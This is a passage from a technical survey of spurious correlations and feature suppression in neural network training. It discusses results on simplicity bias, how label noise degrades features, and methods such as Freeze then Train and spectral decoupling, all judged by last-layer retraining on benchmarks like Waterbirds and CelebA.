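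The proof divides training into several phases. In a very short first phase, the weights on the spurious position line up with the signs of the last-layer weights. The spurious feature then grows exponentially and dominates. Once the network classifies the majority examples with a large margin, learning slows and the core feature remains suppressed.

The theorem applies when the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. After about as many training steps as the network would need to learn the core feature without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group.

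The number of minority examples can still grow without limit. For example, if the minority share is 1/(log d)², the batch size that the theorem requires puts more than d(log d)⁴ minority examples in every training step. Many minority examples are therefore not enough if they are too small a share of the data and training stops at that point.

A constant minority share seems to give a different result. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns the core feature while keeping the spurious one, and develops separate groups of neurons for the two. This agrees with what Qiu and colleagues found in 2024. The theorem bounds the network's predictions, so it doesn't directly establish how accurately a new last layer could recover the core feature.

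#### Experiments that come close

Qiu and colleagues' experiments with limited and unlimited data come closest to testing the effect of minority-group size when the group's share of the data is fixed. With unlimited examples, the spurious correlation only delayed learning of the core feature, but with tens of thousands of examples, the networks sometimes never learned it well. However, the majority group grew along with the minority group, so the benefit may have come from the additional majority examples.

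Comparing datasets also gives weak evidence that a smaller minority group degrades core features. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy after retraining is about 30 points lower on Waterbirds than on CelebA. The smallest group makes up about 1% of each training set, but it has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. However, Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the small size of Waterbirds as a whole, and hair color is an easier feature than bird type.

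Fazla and Hashemi's results bear on the opposite case, in which the minority group's share changes but its number of examples can't increase. They selected 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images, by scoring the difficulty of the bird and the background separately. Training an ERM network on this subset improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The subset can't contain more minority images than the full dataset, so the gain must come from a better mix of examples. But they measured accuracy with the original last layer, so the features may not have improved.

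These results suggest different outcomes for the two datasets with 99% correlation, even though their gradients are equal. The dataset of 5 million examples is closer to the unlimited case, because one pass through it gives the network 1,000 times as many updates as a pass through the smaller one, and far more exceptions than it can easily memorize. The network should therefore learn the core feature, but late. With 5,000 examples, the outcome depends more on how hard the core feature is and on whether the network memorizes the 50 exceptions first.

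Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data would allow a direct test because it can be generated in any quantity. One set of runs could keep 500 minority examples and increase the majority from 500 to 50,000. Another could keep the minority at 1% and increase the total. Retraining the last layer after each run would show whether learning the core feature depends more on the minority's share of the data or on its number of examples.

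## How an easier feature suppresses a harder one

In Dominoes at 100% correlation, training helped the network distinguish 7s from 9s but taught it almost nothing about cars and trucks. The upper digit predicted the label equally well in both cases, so the difference came from the lower image. Cars and trucks are harder to tell apart. Two years earlier, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had studied this kind of competition in *What shapes feature representations?* by measuring how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from a network before and after training. This comparison can reveal suppression in the strict sense, where accuracy falls below the untrained level.

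### Shape, texture and color

Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 synthetic images, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. In a second dataset, small copies of one letter make up a larger letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights for 90 epochs, froze them, and fitted the linear classifiers on images in which the features were independent. For AlexNet they used the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, and for ResNet-50 the activations before and after the final average pooling.

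The classifiers could already read much of this information from the untrained networks. They read color perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate on shape and least accurate on texture, though both were above the 14.3% expected from guessing. On the letters, where guessing gives 4.3%, they read both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50 before pooling.

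Hermann and Lampinen first trained networks to classify one feature while the others varied independently. Training made the target feature more readable unless it was already maximally readable. The irrelevant features became less readable than before training, but they could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

They then made two features predict the label equally well. Each of seven shapes always had its own color in one version and its own texture in the other. The training sets had 4,900 images.

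| Features that predict the label | More readable after training | Where the other feature fell below its untrained level |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | Color | Shape: AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer; ResNet-50 after pooling |
| Shape and texture | Shape | Texture: AlexNet's last convolutional layer |

Shape predicted the label perfectly, but after training on shape and color together, it was less readable than in a network with random weights. In both pairs, the networks favored the feature that was more readable before training. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features training will favor. Two pairs are weak support for a general rule, but their experiment with non-visual data gave a similar result.

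### Partial correlation

In another set of runs, the core feature always determined the label, and the spurious feature matched it at rates from 10% to 90%. Each feature has ten possible values, so a 10% match rate means no correlation.

Training always made the core feature more readable than it was in the untrained network. It usually left the spurious feature as readable as before or made it less readable, and the drop in readability was roughly constant over a wide range of correlations. At a correlation of 90%, however, training made the spurious feature slightly more readable.

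A feature unrelated to the label therefore lost about as much readability as one that matched it half the time, so most of that loss can't have come from the correlation. To show that a correlation in the training data made a feature less readable, researchers need to compare the network with one trained on uncorrelated data.

Training improved the core feature at every correlation up to 90%, but at 100%, with color as the competitor, shape fell below its untrained level. At 90%, about 490 of the 4,900 training images broke the pattern, so a network couldn't fit every image using the spurious feature alone. Hermann and Lampinen didn't test correlations between 90% and 100%. The change resembles the one in Dominoes, where cars and trucks were still readable at 99%. These results don't support a rule that each increase in correlation does more damage to the core feature.

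### A linear feature against an XOR

Hermann and Lampinen's strongest case of a lost core feature uses strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 positions contain a feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contain an XOR feature, which depends on whether two particular positions differ, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model.

The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time. The linear feature matched it between 50% (useless) and 100% of the time, depending on the run. A five-layer fully connected network was trained on only 256 examples, and its reliance on each feature was then tested by making the other one uninformative.

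When the linear feature was unreliable, the network used the XOR feature. But it already preferred the linear feature at 80% reliability, although the XOR feature alone would have given 90% accuracy. The features' errors were independent, so the expected numbers of examples at that point are easy to calculate:

- XOR right and linear wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 × 256 ≈ 46 examples
- Linear right and XOR wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 × 256 ≈ 20 examples

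The other 190 examples don't favor either feature. The XOR feature's advantage comes from a difference of about 26 examples, while the linear feature is much easier to find. Before training, a linear classifier could read the linear feature with about 75% accuracy but couldn't read the XOR feature.

The linear feature stayed fairly readable even when it was useless for the task, while the XOR feature was reliably readable only when the network used it. To check whether the information was present in a nonlinear form, Hermann and Lampinen trained probes with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better than linear probes.

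A probe could still read individual input positions with about 80% accuracy even when the feature they belonged to was irrelevant. If the errors on the two positions are independent, combining the readings gives the correct XOR only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Strictly speaking, this is a failure to learn rather than suppression, because the XOR feature was unreadable to begin with. The result for last-layer retraining is the same.

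### Extreme simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, also from 2020, Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on images that joined digits and photographs relied entirely on the simplest feature. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. For example, a simple boundary based on color can separate white swans from all bears except polar bears, while a boundary based on shape could be almost perfect but would have to be more complex.

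In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, the simplest coordinate is linear, with one class on each side of zero. In a "slab" coordinate, the classes alternate along the line, so a coordinate with seven slabs needs a boundary with six pieces. The networks relied only on the linear coordinate, even when 249 slab coordinates predicted the label equally well. After the researchers removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs.

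The experimenters then made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it alone could give at most 95% accuracy. Each seven-slab coordinate alone could still give 100%. The networks scored 94% to 95% on test data, and randomizing the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't change this. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Ensembles and adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, also left the networks insensitive to the slabs.

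These tests measure which features a network uses, not which it represents, but a theorem by Shah and colleagues gives a little information about representation. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the weights on the linear coordinate grow to roughly √d times those on a three-slab coordinate. The slab weights stay close to their random starting values. In this model, training neither teaches the network the complex feature nor erases it, and a new last layer could still use whatever the random weights provide.

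The stage of training may also matter. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* finds that simplicity bias grows stronger late in training on data with an XOR-like pattern, and suggests that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new data. Its image experiments support this. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM's scores after retraining stayed roughly level during long training on the standard benchmarks.

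### Predictivity and availability

A network may prefer a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

A feature's predictivity is the probability that it gives the correct label. For a feature whose sign indicates the class, this is the probability that the sign matches the label. A feature's availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity would justify. One study varied availability in two ways, by multiplying a feature by a larger scale factor and by passing it through random nonlinear layers that made it harder to recover.

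"Shortcut bias" is a network's reliance on the more available feature minus the reliance of the statistically best classifier. The comparison is necessary because even the best classifier uses a less reliable feature when it adds information. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, networks were biased toward an equally predictive feature with a larger scale. With a large enough difference in scale, they were biased even toward a less predictive feature, such as one that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's scale. Deeper networks were more biased.

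Hermann and colleagues also derived when availability outweighs predictivity in a very wide two-layer network with ReLU activations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. For example, a core feature with a = 1 and μ = 1 predicts the class correctly 84% of the time. A competing feature with a = 2 and μ = 0.6 is correct only 73% of the time, but the network is more sensitive to it because its product is 1.2 rather than 1. The derivation uses several approximations, including very little variation within each class, so the formula is better at predicting which feature the network is more sensitive to than by how much.

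Hermann and colleagues' theory predicts no bias toward the larger-scale feature in linear networks. This seems to contradict Holstege and colleagues' toy model, where logistic regression favors that feature. The results probably differ because the toy model's training examples are perfectly separable, while the classes in Hermann and colleagues' simulations overlap. When classes overlap, multiplying a feature by ten just divides its best weight by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged.

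They found a similar bias in ResNet-18 on natural images. On Waterbirds images, with bird type kept 99% predictive, strengthening the background correlation lowered accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted, far more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's color raised accuracy. These changes didn't change how well the background label predicted the class, so they support availability as a separate cause of the bias. But the experiments measured how much the network relied on each feature, so they don't show that bird type became harder to decode from the network.

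A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label may be harder to separate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses its own measure of availability, taken from the network, and finds that availability rises with this correlation. The paper also finds that the large number of landbirds in Waterbirds acted as another shortcut. The measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than the landbird one, so a dataset with several shortcuts may not have a single "easy feature" to compare with the core feature.

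### Readable features that take up little of the representation

When two features predict the same label, the network can ignore one of them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) avoided this by giving each feature its own output. A network received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. It did both with perfect accuracy on test data.

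The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the activations than the hard one did. With only the two directions of greatest variation kept, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning, because training on the hard feature first narrowed it. A hard feature can also be encoded in more ways, so the network might represent its components instead of the final answer. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

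The bias toward easy features has exceptions. Convolutional networks without residual connections (links that skip layers) represented color most strongly, but ResNets favored shape on the same images, even though they learned color faster. Fully connected networks trained with moderate dropout and the Adam optimizer also slightly favored the hard feature.

This imbalance carries over to classifiers fitted to these activations, so it affects measurements of core-feature quality. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Last-layer retraining on balanced data prevents this because the easy feature no longer predicts the label, but a core feature with little variation still needs large weights, which a penalty on weight size discourages. Holstege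 and colleagues found that whitening the activations can improve last-layer retraining. The standard procedure already rescales each activation separately, but whitening also removes the correlations between them. A low score after retraining may therefore mean that the core feature is only weakly represented.

### How common is suppression?

Kirichenko and colleagues accept that researchers can construct cases where training suppresses a predictive feature, but they hold that networks still learn the core feature well in many difficult practical cases. In their summary of the Dominoes results, the core feature is readable if the correlation is below 100% or if the core feature isn't much more complex than the spurious one. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that practitioners shouldn't assume a network will use, or even represent, every feature relevant to the label.

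The table compares the two sides' experiments without pretraining.

| Experiment | Training examples | Competing feature matches label | Core feature matches label | Core feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, images | 4,900 | 10% to 90% | 100% | More readable than before |
| Hermann and Lampinen, images | 4,900 | 100% | 100% | Sometimes less readable than before |
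| Hermann and Lampinen, XOR | 256 | 80% | 90% | Network prefers the linear feature, and the XOR becomes hard to read |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | Up to about 10,000 | 95% or 99% | 100% | Nearly as readable as without the digit |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | Up to about 10,000 | 100% | 100% | Depends on the lower image |

The two image experiments largely agree. In both, networks retained the core feature when the spurious correlation was partial, and the serious losses occurred at 100%. The XOR experiment conflicts with them, because its network neglected the more reliable core feature even though the competing feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

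None of these networks were pretrained, so pretraining can't explain that difference. The amount of data is a more likely explanation. With unlimited examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned even parity features, which generalize XOR, at 99% correlation. But Hermann and Lampinen's network learned the XOR feature from only 256 examples when the linear feature was weak. Scarce data alone therefore didn't cause the failure, though it may have made competition from the linear feature harder to overcome.

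The kind of difficulty matters too. A network that detects only a beak or only webbed feet has some evidence about the bird and can improve from there, whereas one position of an XOR gives no evidence. The XOR feature was also wrong for 10% of examples, while the core features in Dominoes were always right. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could rerun the XOR experiment with more examples, and separately with a core feature that is always right.

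Results on standard benchmarks mostly support Kirichenko and colleagues. Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correlated data raised scores after last-layer retraining for every network they tested on CelebA, the satellite images and the chest X-rays. Fine-tuning should have lowered those scores if correlated data usually suppressed core features. Pretraining doesn't fully explain these results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA from random weights, and retraining the last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. A network trained only on the balanced validation images reached 77.8%, so the first network had learned something about hair color from the biased data.

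A core feature can improve during training and still end up worse than it would have without the spurious correlation. This may have happened on MultiNLI, where BERT without pretraining learned the negation shortcut much better than the relation between the sentences. The result looks like a natural-language version of Hermann and Lampinen's XOR result, but without a comparison to a network trained on data that lacks the correlation, the low score on the relation could just reflect how hard the task is.

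On ImageNet, too, poor use of shape comes partly from the last layer and may come partly from the feature extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, so the extractor had kept shape information that the old last layer underused. Training the whole network on those altered images gave 81.4%. The gap suggests that the original extractor represented shape less well, although the new last layer may also have still relied too much on texture.

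Work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions. Lampinen and colleagues' *Representation biases* (2025) reports that researchers have found similar biases toward simple features in larger networks trained on more natural data. They describe a study by Fel and colleagues in which ImageNet networks learned simpler features earlier and relied on them more, but still used complex features in their decisions. This effect is weaker than the complete neglect of complex features in Shah and colleagues' data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues had already noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the extreme demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets, where features are easier to define.

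In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), color remained linearly readable from the activations of a network trained to classify clothing, even when the experimenters had assigned color at random. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training only partly removes irrelevant features. But color is easy to read, so the result is weak evidence about whether a hard core feature would remain readable.

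LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) point out that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both features. They call this assumption highly nontrivial and say it still lacks theoretical justification. The assumption may fail in their own XOR model.

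## When noise makes training damage the core feature

In 2023, Ye and colleagues partly justified that assumption. They proved that, in a simple linear model, last-layer retraining works well if the core feature predicts the training labels more reliably than the spurious feature does. If it predicts them less reliably, it may be impossible to recover the core feature accurately with any new last layer. In their experiments, training on noisy labels sometimes made pretrained networks' features worse.

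### Two noisy readings of one label

Let s be the core signal, a weighted sum of the core inputs. The label is y = s + ε_core, where ε_core is random error. In the training data, the spurious feature is z = y + ε_spu, where ε_spu is also random noise. In the test data, z = ε_spu, so it carries no information about the label. The two noise terms are independent, with standard deviations η_core and η_spu.

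The spurious feature matches the label even when the label is wrong. A chest drain could be such a feature, because doctors insert it after diagnosing a collapsed lung, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

Training has to decide how much weight to give each feature:

1. Put weight a on s and weight c on z. The prediction error is a·s + c·z − y.
2. Substituting for z and y turns this into (a + c − 1)s − (1 − c)ε_core + c·ε_spu.
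3. The term in s vanishes when a = 1 − c, so the best weights add up to 1.
4. The mean squared error is then a²η_core² + (1 − a)²η_spu², which is smallest at

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²).

This α is the core feature's share of the weight. The same rule gives the best weighted average of readings from two instruments, with more weight on the less noisy one. With noise of 0.1 on the core side and 0.3 on the spurious side, α = 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9. If we swap the two noise levels, α falls to 0.1.

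If the labels are perfectly clean and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong, α = 1 no matter how strong the correlation is. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that networks with unlimited clean examples eventually learned the core feature even at 99% correlation.

### Why a new last layer can't undo the mixture

Suppose the representation is a single activation, h = αs + (1 − α)z. On test data z is pure noise, so h contains only a fraction α of the core signal. A new last layer can restore the signal to full size by dividing by α, but this gives

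h/α = s + ((1 − α)/α) ε_spu,

so it also magnifies the spurious noise.

| | Core noise 0.1, spurious noise 0.3 | Core noise 0.3, spurious noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core share α | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Multiplier 1/α | 1.1 | 10 |
| Spurious noise after rescaling | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Squared error, relative to the best possible | 1.1 times | 10 times |

Retraining can reduce the damage by restoring only part of the signal. If s has a variance of 1, the best multiplier in the right-hand column is about 5.5, which still leaves an error about six times the minimum.

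A wider representation could avoid the problem, because a new last layer can cancel the spurious part when two activations mix the features differently. A narrow representation may have only one mixture. In the theory, the representation has fewer activations than the input has dimensions, and the proof for the unfavorable case assumes that only one combination of activations produces the core signal. That combination is the trained one divided by α, so it still contains the spurious part.

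### The two theorems

Ye and colleagues analyze a network f(x) = xWb, where W is the feature extractor and b the last layer. The network trains on unlimited data with a squared loss and an infinitely small learning rate. The core signal must lie along directions in which the core inputs vary by more than the noise, and the representation must be wide enough to hold those directions. After the network trains for time t, they replace b with the best last layer for the test data. The lowest possible test loss is L* = η_core²/2, because no model can predict the random error in the labels.

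The favorable case is η_core < η_spu. If the network's combined weights Wb stay away from zero during training, then

test loss ≤ (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) L* + O(1/t),

where the last term shrinks toward zero as training continues. For noises of 0.1 and 0.3, the loss ends up at most 11% above the minimum.

In the unfavorable case, η_core > η_spu, the loss has a lower bound instead. If the part of W that reads the core inputs, W₁, has full column rank at the end of training (the single-combination condition), then

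final test loss / L* ≥ 1 + (η_core² / 2η_spu²) × min(1, 1/(2η_spu² ‖Σ⁻¹‖ ‖W₁⁺‖²)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the core inputs and W₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W₁. The minimum is at most 1 and is smaller when W₁ gives little weight to some combination of core inputs. With noise values of 0.3 and 0.1, the bound can be as high as 5.5 times the lowest possible loss.

Just below the point where the two noises are equal, the upper bound already allows twice the minimum loss, so these results don't imply a sudden change at that point. The lower bound compares the trained network with the best possible one, so it doesn't prove that training made the features worse than they were at the start. The evidence for that claim comes from experiments.

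The model also leaves out that some features are harder to learn than others. In Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, the network preferred the linear feature even when the XOR feature was more reliable. A network may therefore still prefer the spurious feature when the core feature is less noisy but much harder to learn.

### Flipping labels in Dominoes and Waterbirds

To test the theory, Ye and colleagues flipped labels in three image datasets and trained networks that started from ImageNet weights. They also retrained the last layers on noisy labels but kept the test labels clean. Core noise here is the share of training images whose core feature contradicts the recorded label. Spurious noise is the same share for the spurious feature, which equals 1 − λ. The formula for α uses variances, so it doesn't apply directly to these error rates.

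When two yes-or-no features disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. In most of these conflicts, that is the core feature if core noise is lower than spurious noise, and the spurious feature if core noise is higher.

In Dominoes, with cars and trucks as the core feature, Ye and colleagues set core noise and spurious noise each to 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, giving 25 combinations. For each combination, they compared accuracy after last-layer retraining with that of the pretrained network before it trained on the task. Training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when core noise was below spurious noise. As core noise rose or spurious noise fell, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss of 12 points, which is suppression in the strict sense.

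Standard Waterbirds is a favorable case, with 5% spurious noise and no added core noise. Ye and colleagues added up to 10% core noise while holding spurious noise at 5%. The scores below are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining. "Pretrained" means the extractor never trained on Waterbirds, and the last three columns show results for training methods described below.

| Core noise | Pretrained | ERM | CVaR-DRO | JTT | Freeze then Train |
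|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| 2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| 8% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 77.8% | 82.0% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 92.4% |
| Average | 92.9% | 91.4% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 93.1% |

ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points at 10% core noise. It began to hurt between 4% and 6% core noise, close to the 5% spurious noise. Accuracy in the pretrained column barely changes, although the last layers there were fitted to equally noisy labels, so the drop under ERM must come from the extractor.

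(There are only two groups here, one per background, because Ye and colleagues didn't want to define groups by labels that might be wrong. The scores aren't comparable with the usual four-group ones.)

The way the noise was added probably made the damage worse. Flipping the label of a landbird on land makes the label disagree with the background, while flipping the label of a landbird on water makes it agree. Half of the flips came from the majority groups and half from the minority groups, to keep spurious noise at 5%. At 10% core noise, the minority half amounts to 5% of the training set, which is nearly every minority image. The recorded label therefore almost always matched the background when bird and background disagreed. If the two kinds of error had been independent, as in the theory, the label would have matched the bird in about a third of these cases.

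CelebA fits the prediction less well. Ye and colleagues removed most of the non-blond women to reduce spurious noise to about 6%. Training improved the worst group by 2.5 points with clean labels and by 0.5 points with 10% core noise. The added noise reduced the benefit, as expected, but didn't make training harmful.

### Why giving errors more weight backfires

CVaR-DRO and JTT are both designed to improve accuracy on minority groups without labels showing which images belong to them. CVaR-DRO minimizes the average loss on the examples with the highest losses. JTT, from *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains one network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the images the first one misclassified. Both methods rely on the minority images being the ones that are hard to classify.

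*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) notes that a large loss can mean either that an image lacks the spurious cue or that its label is wrong. If the first network in the Waterbirds experiment relies only on the background, it misclassifies about 240 training images at every noise level. With clean labels, all of them are useful minority images. At 6% core noise, about 144 of them are majority images with flipped labels, and at 10% nearly all of them are. Giving the mislabelled images more weight trains the next network to get the bird wrong.

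JTT's scores decline fairly steadily, which fits this explanation, but CVaR-DRO's do not. CVaR-DRO kept up with ERM until 4% noise, then scored exactly 77.8% three times, both on average and on the worst group. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images on each background, so its retrained classifier was probably labeling every image a landbird. Ye and colleagues used settings tuned on clean data, and other settings might have prevented this collapse. The 85.7% average is therefore a poor estimate of how much CVaR-DRO usually degrades features.

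### Freeze then Train

Ye and colleagues proposed protecting some features from the labels altogether. Their method, Freeze then Train, has two stages:

1. Run the training images through the pretrained network and find the directions in which its activations vary most (principal component analysis). Keep these as a fixed part of the representation. This stage doesn't use the labels.
2. Train a second copy of the network with ERM to supply the remaining features, together with a last layer that reads both parts.

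By default, a quarter of the features are frozen. After training, the last layer is refitted as usual.

In the linear model, this method reaches the lowest possible test loss for almost any combination of noises, provided it freezes enough directions. The frozen and trained parts contain different mixtures of the two features, so a new last layer can cancel the spurious one. For example, if the frozen part contains s + 0.5z and the trained part contains 0.1s + 0.9z, subtracting the trained part from 1.8 times the frozen part leaves 1.7s.

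On noisy Waterbirds, Freeze then Train averaged 93.1%, compared with 91.4% for ERM. It lost half a point with clean labels and gained almost 5 points at 10% core noise. But the pretrained features alone averaged 92.9%. Most of the benefit on this dataset came from keeping bird features that the network already had. (Freezing half of the features instead gave 93.6%.)

The other datasets are better tests of whether combining the two parts helps. On CelebA, Freeze then Train averaged 94.5%, against 94.2% for ERM and 92.2% for the pretrained features. It beat ERM by an average of 4.1 points across the 25 Dominoes settings. It also beat ERM and group DRO on average in the domain-shift tests. But it needs a good starting point, because principal components of a randomly initialized network aren't useful. If label-free methods can't find the core feature, Freeze then Train may do no better than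 ERM.

### Other kinds of label error

Label errors do more harm when they favor the spurious feature. If every Waterbirds label has the same 30% chance of being flipped, the label does not match the bird in 30% of the images and does not match the background in 32%. The core feature is still slightly more reliable, so this noise does not produce the theory's unfavorable case.

Label noise can still ruin a method that depends on groups or losses. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that randomly flipping 30% of labels cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.6% to 52.2%, and flipping 10% cut it to 72.9%. If group DRO assigns groups by the recorded labels, its "waterbirds on land" group at 10% noise would include about 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabelled landbirds.

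These scores come from each method's own final classifier, so they don't measure how much bird information remained in the extractor. Another result suggests that noisy labels don't have to destroy that information. Jo and colleagues gave more weight to training images whose pretrained features resembled those of correctly labelled minority images, then trained with ERM. At 30% noise, this network reached 85.3% accuracy on the worst group, so its representation must have supported at least that accuracy.

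Label errors confined to the minority groups are more harmful. Mislabelling 60% of the minority-group images in Waterbirds makes only 3% of all labels wrong, but the background then predicts the labels better than the bird does, with an error rate of 2% against 3%. Here, the worst-group accuracy of a method that corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbors fell to 7.5%, while the method of Jo and colleagues still reached 78.3%.

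Their comparison on colored digits comes closest to testing a different training objective in the theory's unfavorable case. The color matches the label in 80% of the training images, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit is the less reliable cue. Retraining the last layer of an ERM network on balanced training images gave 59.8% accuracy on the worst group, while group DRO reached 73.1%, close to the 75% that the noise allows. On Waterbirds, the two methods differed by only 0.4 points. But retraining the last layer on training images understates the quality of ERM's features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, using training data instead of held-out data lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.6 points on CelebA and 12.1 on CivilComments, so this could explain nearly all of the 13-point gap on colored digits. Retraining the last layers of both networks on held-out images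 would show whether group DRO learns better features than ERM when the core feature is the noisier one.

Waterbirds also has unintentional label errors. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as water birds, probably because "eastern" and "western" both contain "tern", the name of a waterbird. Three of the 200 species would make up about 1.5% of the images, which is still below the 5% spurious noise. Unlike random flips, these errors are consistent within a species, so a network can learn them.

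*MaskTune* corrected the labels, removed images that contained several birds, and reports 80.8% worst-group accuracy for ERM, compared with 60% in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiment. It didn't test the two corrections separately. Much of the gain may come from different training settings, since Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network had already reached about 74% on the uncorrected data. Retraining the last layers of two networks, one trained on the original labels and one on the corrected labels, would show whether these natural label errors harm the features.

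## Training methods that aim at the representation itself

Izmailov and colleagues ended their 2022 comparison with the open question of whether any training method can produce much better core features than ERM for a given base model. Group DRO and simple reweighting had not, but they only change how much weight each example gets. For future work, they suggested ensembles and the ideas in *Gradient Starvation* and *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022).

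A fair comparison uses the same architecture, starting weights and training data for the new method and ERM, then retrains both last layers on the same held-out images. Without this retraining, the new method's whole gain could come from a better last layer. ERM also needs careful tuning, because its learning rate alone can change accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Penalizing large outputs

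With the ordinary logistic loss, a network can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger, even if they all come from one easy feature. Spectral decoupling, the method that *Gradient Starvation* proposes, removes this incentive. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output. For an example with margin m, the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (κ/2) m²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. For κ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6 and rises beyond it.

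In the logistic model with one core weight w_c and one spurious weight w_s, majority examples have a margin of w_c + w_s and minority examples a margin of w_c − w_s. Under this method, every example has its lowest loss at the same margin, so the best solution makes the two margins equal, which requires w_s = 0 at any correlation below 100%. With ordinary weight decay, the best solution keeps some spurious weight, because that helps the many majority examples more than it hurts the few minority examples.

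However, the penalty doesn't make the network learn the core feature faster at first. Suppose training again fits the spurious weight first. At 95% correlation and κ = 0.1, that weight stops at 1.43 instead of 2.94, which leaves a larger logistic gradient for the core weight. But the penalty also opposes any further increase in the majority margins, and the two effects cancel exactly. The core weight still starts with a gradient of 2λ(1 − λ) for any κ. At 100% correlation this gradient is zero, so the penalty can't help in this model once the spurious weight has fitted the data.

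*Gradient Starvation* gives a more general version of the same result for very wide networks. Under weight decay, the trained network's response to a feature is proportional to the square of that feature's strength. Under spectral decoupling, this factor disappears, and the response depends on how consistently the feature matches the label across examples.

The method also restored the curved boundary in the two-dimensional task where dropout, weight decay and longer training had all failed. That task has no minority examples, so the explanation must differ a little from the one above. A network that uses only horizontal position probably gives large outputs to points far from the gap and small outputs to points near it. Such unequal outputs increase the penalty, so the network can lower its loss by using vertical position too.

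Neither result shows that the neglected feature became easier to read from the representation. Chew and Wang tested this in 2026 on Spuco-Animals, a four-class task in which background correlates with animal type. They trained a network with spectral decoupling, froze it, and applied last-layer retraining and their own attention module. Both methods scored higher on this network than on one trained with ERM, which is evidence that spectral decoupling did make the feature easier to read.

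The evidence is still limited. It covers one dataset, and Chew and Wang plot the improvement without stating its size. Their standard network, a ResNet-18, starts from random weights, so it had more to learn than a pretrained network would. On this dataset, ERM with last-layer retraining reached only 63.2% average accuracy on the minority groups.

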